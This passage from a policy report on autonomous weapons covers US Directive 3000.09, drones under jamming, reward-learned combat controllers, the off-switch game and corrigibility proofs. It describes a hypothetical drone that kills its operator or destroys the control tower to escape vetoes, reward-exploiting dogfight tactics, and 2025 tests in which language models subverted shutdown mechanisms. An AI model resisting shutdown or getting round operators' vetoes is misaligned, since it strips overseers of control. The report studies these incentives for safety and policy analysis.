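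The 2023 version, which replaced it, has no such sentence, but much of its effect remains through the review rules. The Department of Defense exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone built to choose its own targets whenever the radio fails has such a mode, so it would normally need senior approval. The 2012 rule wasn't an absolute ban either, because a weapon that fell outside it could also go to senior review.

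The change matters more for behaviour that nobody intended. The old text specifically required designers to ensure that losing the link would not cause a robot to choose a new target. The new text lists communications loss and jamming among the possible causes of failure, along with software errors and decoys. Under it, designers are to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives.

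The directive's clause on time and area limits partly fills the gap. If a weapon cannot keep to those limits while the link is down, it has to end the engagement because it cannot reach an operator. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the 2012 text limited only time, and concludes that the Department can no longer field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". But a robot still within its time and area limits, like the one at the farm, could continue a cancelled attack without breaking this clause.

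The 2023 text also exempts from senior review some supervised defensive weapons that operate away from the people they protect. Scharre points out that under the old rule, people close to the weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. If the link to a remote weapon fails, there may be nobody close enough to do this.

It is unclear why the Department removed the sentence on communications. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, commented only on the changes he considered most significant and did not mention this one. Human Rights Watch objected to the removal of a nearby phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. An official told Human Rights Watch that the Department had removed the word "control" there for "technical accuracy".

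No later public text appears to have restored the rule. The presidential memorandum that ordered the directive's update calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A jammed robot could meet that standard by carrying out its last order or by stopping until it receives another. NDTV quotes a prediction in the April 2026 targeting doctrine that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This prediction doesn't amend the directive.

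### Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, in an operation it called Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked several Russian airfields with small drones smuggled nearby in lorries. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. Satellite pictures and video confirm that bombers burned at more than one base, and Russia's defence ministry admitted that aircraft had caught fire in two regions. American officials told Reuters they estimated that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about half of those were destroyed.

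The SBU also said that some drones lost their signal, used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and detonated their warheads automatically at the designated targets. This describes a "continue" fallback, but the SBU's statement is the only evidence for it. The videos that Ukraine released came from drones with working links, so they are poor evidence about drones that had lost their signal.

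Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the software could do more. It says operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal, and could identify and prioritise targets with its own computer vision. The American rule of 2012 would have allowed a drone to fly on to a bomber that its pilot had chosen, but to choose between bombers only if an operator had already selected that particular group of aircraft.

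Parked bombers are also an unusually easy case because they don't move, they look like nothing else on the airfield, and few civilians stand near them. Just Security gives a harder example, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation that it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. With a working link, an operator could decide whether a lone tank in a wood still counts as part of the target, but under jamming the software has to make that decision or the drones have to abandon the attack.

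### Choosing targets under jamming

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. The brief item does not name a drone or cite a particular attack, so it is better evidence of what journalists were hearing than of how often this happens.

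Accounts of individual weapons are more specific but still disputed or second-hand. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in February 2025, as autonomous. According to Just Security, it can operate where jamming prevents radio control, and can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine, the source, is at war with Russia but has access to wreckage. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to its operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously.

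A missing data connection doesn't prove that software chose the target. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, for example, could lose their link and keep pursuing a target that a person had already selected. An investigator would need the drone's records, or at least its software, to tell whether a person or software chose the target, but the explosion usually destroys both.

Jamming gives militaries a reason to let the software choose targets. If every drone turns back when it loses its link, a cheap jammer can protect a column of tanks. Semafor reports that British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that one argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

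The argument for letting a drone choose its own target is strong when the alternative is a drone that needs a pilot until the last second. It is weaker when the alternative is a drone that can finish an attack on a target selected before the jamming began, since that drone already defeats a jammer placed close to the tanks. Letting the drone choose helps most when jamming covers the whole approach and the enemy keeps moving, but that is also when the commander's information is oldest and she cannot call the drone back.

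Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The operator can still see the drone's video and cancel an attack, but the cable adds weight and limits range. It can also snag on a tree or break, so these drones too need a setting for what to do when the link is lost.

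## When the ranking is learned from training

Engineers can train a robot's controller by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, instead of writing down the robot's priorities. They award points for some results and deduct points for others, then run many simulations while an algorithm adjusts the controller to score higher. The finished controller is usually a neural network, a very large set of numbers that turns sensor readings into commands. It contains no list of priorities that a commander could read, so people have to infer them from the robot's behaviour.

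### How rewards become priorities

Suppose engineers train the robot at the crossing and want it to prefer capture to killing. They award 30 points for a prisoner and 10 for stopping the man any other way. In their simulator, firing works 90% of the time and earns 9 points on average. The simulated men rarely surrender, so advancing brings in a prisoner once in 100 attempts and earns 0.3 points on average. The robot learns to fire, even though a prisoner is worth three times as much. If 60% of real men surrendered, advancing would earn 18 points on average, but the robot would already have learned not to advance.

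The learned order depends on the points, on how the simulated world responds, and on which situations come up often enough for the controller to learn from them. An engineer who checked only the points would find capture at the top, as intended, and could miss that the controller had learned a different order.

### The simulated dogfights of 2020

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether software could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s. In August 2020 the winning program, from Heron Systems, fought an experienced F-16 pilot and beat him 5–0. In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), DeMay, White and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the contest credit the program's success against other programs to "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks".

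The Center for Public Integrity reported at the time that Heron's program turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, human pilots normally may not face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents, but it also makes sense in combat because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris.

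The contest's scoring explains why head-on attacks paid. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe it in their account of Lockheed Martin's program, which came second. An aircraft did damage while its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away, inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. With d as the distance in feet:

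damage per second = (3,000 − d)/2,500

The damage rate rises from zero at 3,000 feet to one at 500 feet. If two aircraft fly straight at each other at a steady speed, three-quarters of the possible damage comes in the nearer half of that range, so a program that turned away at 1,750 feet would give up most of its points. The simulator's reward counted only damage to the opponent, with no deduction for a near miss. Heron may have added its own rewards, so the scoring explains why the tactic scored well but not exactly how the program learned it.

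Programs like these rarely learn from the official score alone, because an untrained program almost never hits anything and so gets no points to learn from. Developers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which they call reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages unintended behaviour.

In Lockheed's program, changing a single reward term changed how the controllers attacked. The team trained three controllers and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. One of the three earned points for getting behind the opponent and lost points for coming too close. For the other two, called shooters, the engineers replaced the reward for position with one for pointing the nose at the opponent from any direction. Both shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

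The two shooters differed only in how their rewards changed with distance.

| Controller | Points for having the opponent in its sights | Points lost when the opponent has it in sight | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive shooter | About 4 at 1,000 feet, falling to 2 at 2,900 | About 4 at 400 feet, falling to 2 at 4,100 | To take the most damaging shots, even if they leave it open to a counter-attack |
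| Conservative shooter | About 3 throughout the range | About 3 throughout the range | To hold a scoring position and evade at any distance |

A pilot might call one agent bold and the other cautious, but the engineers did not rank survival against attack in either. Instead, a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the simulated fights, and the team adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right.

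A test of a learned controller on one computer can also be imperfect evidence of what it will do on another. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks, given identical inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different models of processor. At 50 commands a second, the differences grew until they sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places.

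The contest had no rule against head-on attacks, so Heron's program did not disobey anyone by using them. Its victory is good evidence that a controller will exploit whatever the scoring leaves out. It is weaker evidence of how the program would fight in the air, because the simulator gave it the opponent's exact position and speed, which no real sensor can provide.

### From the simulator to real aircraft

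DARPA next put learned controllers into the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. DARPA (2023) reported that four organisations had flown different programs on it, with a safety pilot aboard to take over if anything went wrong. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft until it broke. The team added one before the live flights.

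The X-62A flew 21 missions before its first dogfights against human pilots in the autumn of 2023. It defended at first and gradually moved to attacking, often within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft. Some of the fights started head-to-head. Breaking Defense reported that the team encoded safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes revised the flight software within a day.

DARPA says the software broke none of the training rules that express pilots' safety and ethical norms, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. This suggests that engineers can add such rules to a learned controller and still have it fight. But DARPA was judging its own programme and the dogfight results are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rules reduced the software's fighting ability.

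If engineers enforce a rule by deducting reward when the robot breaks it, a larger reward can outweigh the deduction. A separate filter, like the one that protects people who surrender, is safer.

The flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* programme page. Johns Hopkins APL announced that the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the cockpit of an AI-piloted F-16 in May of that year. The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand uncrewed aircraft over the next decade to fly alongside its fighters, and the first two prototypes flew in 2025.

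### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone. As he told it, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. When its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it from attacking.

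News outlets around the world reported this as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he still called the outcome plausible.

The imagined reward does produce the result he described. Suppose ten missile sites are worth 10 points each, and the operator refuses permission for three of them.

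| What the drone does | Points at first | Points after a deduction of 50 for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every refusal | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator and attacks all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower and attacks all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

The deduction prevents only one of the two ways of avoiding a refusal. A better rule would award points only for sites the operator has approved, because a drone without an operator could then earn nothing. The drone could still earn more by getting more approvals, for example by leaving a nearby civilian out of its report.

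*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) develops this into a general argument. If software treats its goal as settled but a person can revoke that goal at any time, that power lowers the score the software can expect. This holds for almost any goal and doesn't require hostility. Teaching the software to value human life should stop it from killing the operator, but not from making the operator less likely to refuse in ways that hurt nobody.

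Clark also finds that a general concern for people's welfare gives the veto only weak protection. Under some simplifying assumptions, it protects the veto only if the share of people who hold the veto is at least as large as the share of the goal that the software would recover by silencing them. The imagined drone would recover three sites out of ten. If its reward covered the welfare of a platoon of 30, at least nine of them would have to hold the veto, but the drone has only one operator.

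Clark describes an incentive but does not predict that a system will act on it. Hamilton's drone could have learned to attack the operator and the tower only in a simulator where destroying them was possible and stopped the refusals. A controller that learns by trial and error would also have had to hit the tower by chance at least once before it could learn that doing so increased its reward. A fixed block on firing at the drone's own side would have prevented both attacks. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose objections Clark discusses, doubts that such incentives are as general as people suppose. He argues that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to keep its options open, but would have no better than even odds of protecting its own survival.

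### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot has a reason not to disable its off switch. In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. It tries to do what benefits the person but is unsure what that is. If the person refuses, the robot has evidence that the action would have been a mistake, whereas Hamilton's drone only loses points.

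Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot cannot tell which, but the person can. The average values are:

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switching off: 0

deferring to a perfectly informed person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = +3.2

Deferring is best even with the imperfect person, and it stays better than the robot switching itself off until she errs about 43% of the time. But this holds only if her decision depends on whether the action is good. If she decided at random, pressing the switch half the time, deferring would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

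A robot that is certain of its judgement gains nothing by deferring. If it is sure that an action is worth 10, it expects 10 from acting and 10 from deferring to a perfectly informed person. If the person errs 20% of the time, it expects only 8 from deferring, so it has a reason to bypass her. It has this reason even if it is wrong about the action's worth, because the calculation uses the robot's belief.

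More generally, let q be the robot's probability that the action is good. With the person who errs 20% of the time, acting is worth 30q − 20 and deferring is worth 12q − 4. The robot defers when q is between 1/3 and 8/9 (about 0.89). Below that range it switches itself off, and above it the robot acts without asking. A camera reading of 95% confidence would therefore lead the robot to act without asking the operator, even if the enemy had fooled it with a decoy.

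Later work supports this. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues conclude that if people are imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it represents its own uncertainty, which a model that gives a single best guess does not do. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also examines robots that face irrational people, but Benavoli and colleagues object that it models an irrational person as someone who always chooses the worse option, which hardly anyone does.

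Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder kind of irrationality, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake:

probability that the person allows the action = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

Here U is the value of the action, and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, she allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. She errs about as often as the person in the first example, but deferring to her is worth slightly more, about 3.4, because fewer of her errors allow the bad action. The formula assumes that people err less when more is at stake. This may not hold in combat, because an operator under fire may do worst when the stakes are highest.

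Some people should not have an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child turn it off. An officer could say the same of an operator who cannot see the river. That argument is risky because designers could also use it to justify removing the switch whenever they trust the machine more than the person.

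### What delay costs in combat

In the basic game, the sender loses nothing by answering. Benavoli and colleagues examine how the best strategy changes when sending a message does involve a loss. In combat, that loss is mostly time.

Suppose the robot loses one point for each second it waits. The operator at the crossing needed about 3.1 seconds to notice a problem and get an order back to the robot. Deferring to her with a 20% error rate is then worth 3.2 − 3.1, or 0.1. If the delay were longer than 3.2 seconds, the robot would do better to switch off, which at the crossing means holding fire. Delay alone does not justify shooting, because shooting without asking is still worth −2.

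The result changes if holding fire is also dangerous. Suppose the good case is the one in which the man is attacking, and failing to stop an attacker loses 5 points. Holding fire now scores −3, and deferring scores 2.6 before any delay. After 4.6 seconds, deferring has fallen to −2, and from then on shooting scores highest, even though the man has a 40% chance of being innocent. The legal filter would still have to block that shot.

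### Ranking deference above the task

Uncertainty leads a robot to defer only while it lasts. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes to make deference the robot's highest objective, however sure the robot is. "Corrigible" means that people can correct the system or shut it down. The robot has five objectives, in strict priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
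2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi enforces this order with a weighted sum. Finite weights cannot reproduce every strict ranking, but they can reproduce this one because the task score has fixed limits and the deference score jumps between −1 and +1. Suppose the task score runs from −20 to +20, and every irreversible action scores −1 on the fourth objective. Weights of 110, 100, 60, 50 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval lowers the robot's total score by 220 points, while the task score can change the total by at most 40.

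Nayebi proves that, in a single decision, the robot always asks for approval, leaves the switch working and tells the truth, even if the person deciding is imperfect. For longer missions, he proves an upper limit on the chance of a violation, and the limit rises with errors in the learned scores and in the robot's planning. Any software agent that the robot creates must inherit the same five objectives, which would matter for a drone that directs other drones.

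Nayebi's proof for longer missions applies only if the discount factor, the value the robot gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now, is very low. The proof requires the margins between the weights to exceed an amount that grows with this factor, and his definitions imply that the factor must be below one-ninth, whatever weights the designer picks. A robot that discounts the future so heavily could hardly plan a route across a field, let alone guard a river until dawn. The result for a single decision does not need this condition.

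Obedience also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and Nayebi proves that the two are logically independent. To show that people benefit from the robot, he assumes a vigilant overseer who switches it off whenever the evidence suggests that acting would be worse than stopping. An operator watching a delayed video of a dark river may not meet that standard.

The game also assumes that the person always answers yes or no, so the proof doesn't cover a robot whose radio is jammed. If silence counts as no approval, jamming stops the robot, just as it stops one that depends on a renewal signal. Delay counts only against the task, which ranks last, so no delay is ever long enough to justify acting without approval. That may be the right rule for shooting at a person, but an active protection system could not work if it had to wait for approval.

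Nayebi uses the halting problem to show that no program can decide, for every agent that someone may have tampered with, whether it will ever break the rules. Inspectors can still check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps. Nayebi also says that the fourth objective needs more work before it suits robots, which choose from a continuous range of movements instead of a short list of actions.

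### Language models that resist shutdown

Some evidence on learned priorities comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers now also use to carry out tasks on computers. Benavoli and colleagues summarise tests by Schlatter and others on several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models sometimes went beyond their instructions and subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

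Developers usually intend the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before it starts work, to outrank a user's requests. Contrary to this ranking, most of the models were more likely to resist shutdown when the testers put the instruction to allow it in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

These tests are good evidence that a model trained to complete tasks can put completion above an instruction to stop, but they don't establish why. The model might have learned that finishing is rewarded, or misjudged which instruction applied. In August 2026, Clark still considered it an open question whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as something to avoid.

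There is much less evidence about weapons. The models in these tests worked on computer tasks, not weapons, so their rate of resistance cannot be used to predict an armed robot's. The controller of a gun turret may be a small network with no information about its own off switch. Still, the tests give armies a reason not to rely on a written instruction to make a language model obey a stop order. A circuit that cuts power to the gun would still work, as long as the model cannot control the circuit.

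### Orders in plain language and the ASIMOV programme

The question is becoming practical because the Pentagon wants commanders to direct groups of drones in ordinary language. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, opened a $100 million prize competition for software that translates such orders into instructions for many uncrewed vehicles. Army researchers had already used a language model as a planner in *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). The model turned a written mission into battle plans within seconds and revised them after human feedback. The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II.

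A plain-language order leaves much of the ranking to the model. If the platoon leader tells a group of drones, "Take him alive, but keep him away from the wood," a model could reasonably read the second half as an exception that permits shooting, or as a second task to be done without killing him. A safer design would have the model write out its inferred ranking so that the platoon leader could correct it before any drone moved. This takes time, and a tired officer may approve a fluent summary without noticing that the two aims are in the wrong order.

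Someone also has to test whether the finished system follows the commander's priorities. In 2024, DARPA started a programme for this called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). Its contractors develop benchmarks and simulated environments rather than weapons. The benchmarks measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it in keeping with military values and a commander's intent. The simulated environments can generate many variations of a scenario, from easy to hard.

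At the crossing, testers could vary the light, the man's distance from the wood and the position of his hands, and compare the robot's choices with the commander's. Suppose the two agree in 950 of 1,000 scenes, and the man surrenders in 50. The robot could have disagreed with the commander in every one of those 50. A useful benchmark would have to report the surrender scenes separately. It would also need many more than 50 of them, because a robot that shot one surrendering man in 100 would have about a 60% chance of passing all 50.

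## Who may set the ranking and who answers for it

Testers can compare a robot's choices with a commander's only if they know whose priorities count. Rules for armed robots therefore need to specify who approves the ranking, who may change it in the field, what testing a change requires, and who is responsible for the result. American policy partly covers all four, but its rules are about weapons and their users and rarely mention a ranking.

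### Approval under Directive 3000.09

The most detailed public rules are in Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023). The directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice unless it is exempt. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must approve it again. The robot at the crossing would need both approvals because no exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets.

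The reviewers check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define that phrase or require a person to approve each shot. A commander who chooses the river, the hours and the target profile is exercising judgement, and the reviewers decide whether that is enough. They also check that the robot can keep to the time and area its commander intends, and that its "target selection and engagement logic" accounts for risks to people who aren't targets. The check on this logic is the closest they come to reviewing a priority list, and it would cover the danger to a fisherman on the bank but not whether the robot should risk itself to take a prisoner.

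Once a weapon is in service, the combatant commanders, who run American operations, must use it in a way that fits its design, testing, training and approval. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially from those of the approved version that the old approval no longer covers it. The directive has no rule for priority lists, so the treatments in this table are inferences.

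| Change to the crossing robot | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| The operator orders it to take the man alive | Ordinary use, if the approved design and the operator's training cover such orders |
| The commander moves survival below stopping the man | Ordinary use, if the reviewers approved a range of lists that includes this one |
| The staff sets a robot built to stop vehicles to stop people | A new senior review, because the targets are different |
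| Engineers retrain the controller with different rewards | New tests, and a new senior review if the changes go beyond the old approval |

A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service, command or agency asks it to. So the people who want a change are usually the first to judge how large it is.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the two approvals and the reviewers' checklist. The duties to test the weapon, train its operators and obtain a legal review are in other parts of the directive, so they still apply.

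The Department's rules on responsibility are much less specific. Its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, and anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. These rules don't specify who must answer for a badly chosen ranking. A June 2026 news report, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, quoted a Pentagon official who placed responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". The official also claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further intervention by an operator.

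### Testing a changed list

After a weapon's first operational tests, the Department requires appropriate testing of any further change, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers may have to examine each new or revised operating state (a recorded status of the system). If engineers change how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole weapon may need operational testing again. Suppose the crossing robot used to go from "damaged" to "return fire", and a new list sends it from "damaged" to "withdraw". This small edit changes the route between states without adding a behaviour, so it could lead to a full retest.

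The number of trials needed to test every ranking grows quickly as objectives are added. To be 95% confident that the robot shoots fewer than one surrendering man in 100, testers need about 300 staged surrenders without a single mistake. Three objectives can be ranked in six ways, so testing each ranking separately would take about 1,800 trials. Ten objectives can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. If the protection for surrendering people is a separate filter that no ranking can override, much of the evidence from one ranking also applies to the others. Some of it may not, because a robot whose ranking makes it advance sees a man's hands from closer than one whose ranking keeps it under cover.

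Reviewers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This would help after a fault like the one in Patriot's target criteria, but each quick correction would also need testing. The Pentagon's office for operational testing oversees much of this work. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

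### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review of the directive every year. Under the update, the Pentagon must choose its AI systems carefully, and those systems must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

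The deadline was 3 September, and no updated directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one privately, since it also withheld its unclassified targeting doctrine of April 2026. If it hasn't, the 2023 directive is still in force. The targeting doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but NDTV reports that it doesn't supply them.

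Some of the memorandum's definitions fit priority lists better than anything in the directive. It defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum requires both, and a robot that followed its commander's ranking but ignored her stop order would be steerable but not controllable. It also defines the chain of command as the people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", so a robot that refused an order to shoot a wounded prisoner would arguably still respect the chain of command.

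Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, assess a memorandum that places accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. Its accountability clause is narrower than that description suggests, since it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations on civil liberties, free speech and surveillance but doesn't mention mistaken attacks. The memorandum also creates no right that an injured person could enforce in court.

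The government argues for adopting AI faster, saying that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that better AI would protect American troops and make attacks precise enough to spare more civilians. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new inventions could make a policy on this technology outdated within six months.

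These are good reasons to revise the directive often, but weaker reasons to drop the senior review. Officials carry out the review before a weapon enters service, and it doesn't delay a commander who changes an approved robot's orders within approved limits. The directive requires senior approval only for substantial changes, and the argument for dropping the review would be stronger if minor software updates needed it too.

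Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected a week after the order. In a letter to the defence secretary (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he questioned whether anyone had properly analysed the risks of such a rapid update, particularly friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to get an ally to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. A badly chosen ranking would make this easier, because an enemy who knew that the crossing robot put its own survival first could have someone threaten it from a crowd of villagers.

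Gallego asked six questions, including how the Pentagon would guard against such manipulation and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He set a deadline of 26 June. When he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter, he had received no reply.

Michael Horowitz, who led the previous update for the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he also thought Congress could usefully protect the human role in decisions to use force. The military has a strong interest in reliability, since an unreliable weapon can kill its own troops. But that interest does not stop anyone from ranking a machine above a stranger's life, because a weapon that follows such a ranking is working as intended.

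### Limits set by a supplier

A company that supplies a robot's planning software may want to set its own limits, such as barring the software from selecting human targets. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang writes that the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon then took coercive action against it. The Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

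NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether the quoted words apply only to modifications or to all the listed actions. The Next Web applies them to all, which would let the government agree to a supplier's restriction.

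A commander can plan around a limit built into a robot, but not around one that the supplier can impose remotely at any time. If she knows before dusk that a robot's software does not select human targets, she can send a different robot. But if the supplier imposes that limit at midnight, a sleeping platoon may lose its guard without warning. This is a strong argument against remote switches, even when the supplier has a good reason to use one.

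The case against limits built in by suppliers is less clear. A supplier may know better than the army how often its model misreads a scene, so its limit could prevent an unlawful killing. But a private company has no responsibility for defending the country, and several suppliers with different limits could leave a commander with robots that refuse different orders. If the government accepted a limit in a contract, that limit would outrank the commander's list, as a design limit does, but the government would have chosen to buy the robot on those terms.

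### Legislation in Congress

Congress could turn much of the directive into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence policy bill. Liang reports that the rules would require weapons to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, and to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of target selection data and logic, and a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also put the senior review into law and prohibit the use of autonomy or AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

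The records could help investigators most. If "logic" includes the ranking and the robot's memory survives, investigators could see which objective came first at the crossing and whether the operator's message had changed it. The repository of near misses might expose a bad ranking before it led to a death. But the bill does not specify who should set the ranking, and NOTUS points out that it doesn't describe what appropriate human judgement would look like. Manual control also depends on a working link unless someone is standing beside the robot.

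The House bill gives the Pentagon more freedom, instructing it to update its own directive while considering many of the same issues. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* adds that the bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's bill on 14 July because of the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its version on 22 July. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that the bill had still not passed on 3 December. The Senate's majority leader hoped to combine it with a measure to keep the government funded after 11 December. Lawmakers had not released the text of a deal,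 so it was unclear whether the committee's rules on autonomy had survived.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. A memorandum of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead it and 1 October 2027 for starting limited operations. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memorandum, the defence secretary is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

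The Senate committee's bill would allow the Pentagon to create such a command, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Liang says its planned responsibilities include joint training and doctrine. These would give it considerable influence over priority lists. It could write a standard list for guarding a crossing, train every operator to use it, and collect reports when the list failed. Today, robots from two services could easily follow different rankings under the same order to "protect the unit".

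The Pentagon also wants the command to have "service-like authorities", including powers over acquisition. Under the directive, the services mostly develop weapons and submit them for review while combatant commanders use them, though Special Operations Command already does both. A headquarters that buys a robot, writes its standard priority list and promotes its use may be slow to report that the list is bad, so outside testing and the senior review matter more.

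### British and Chinese policy

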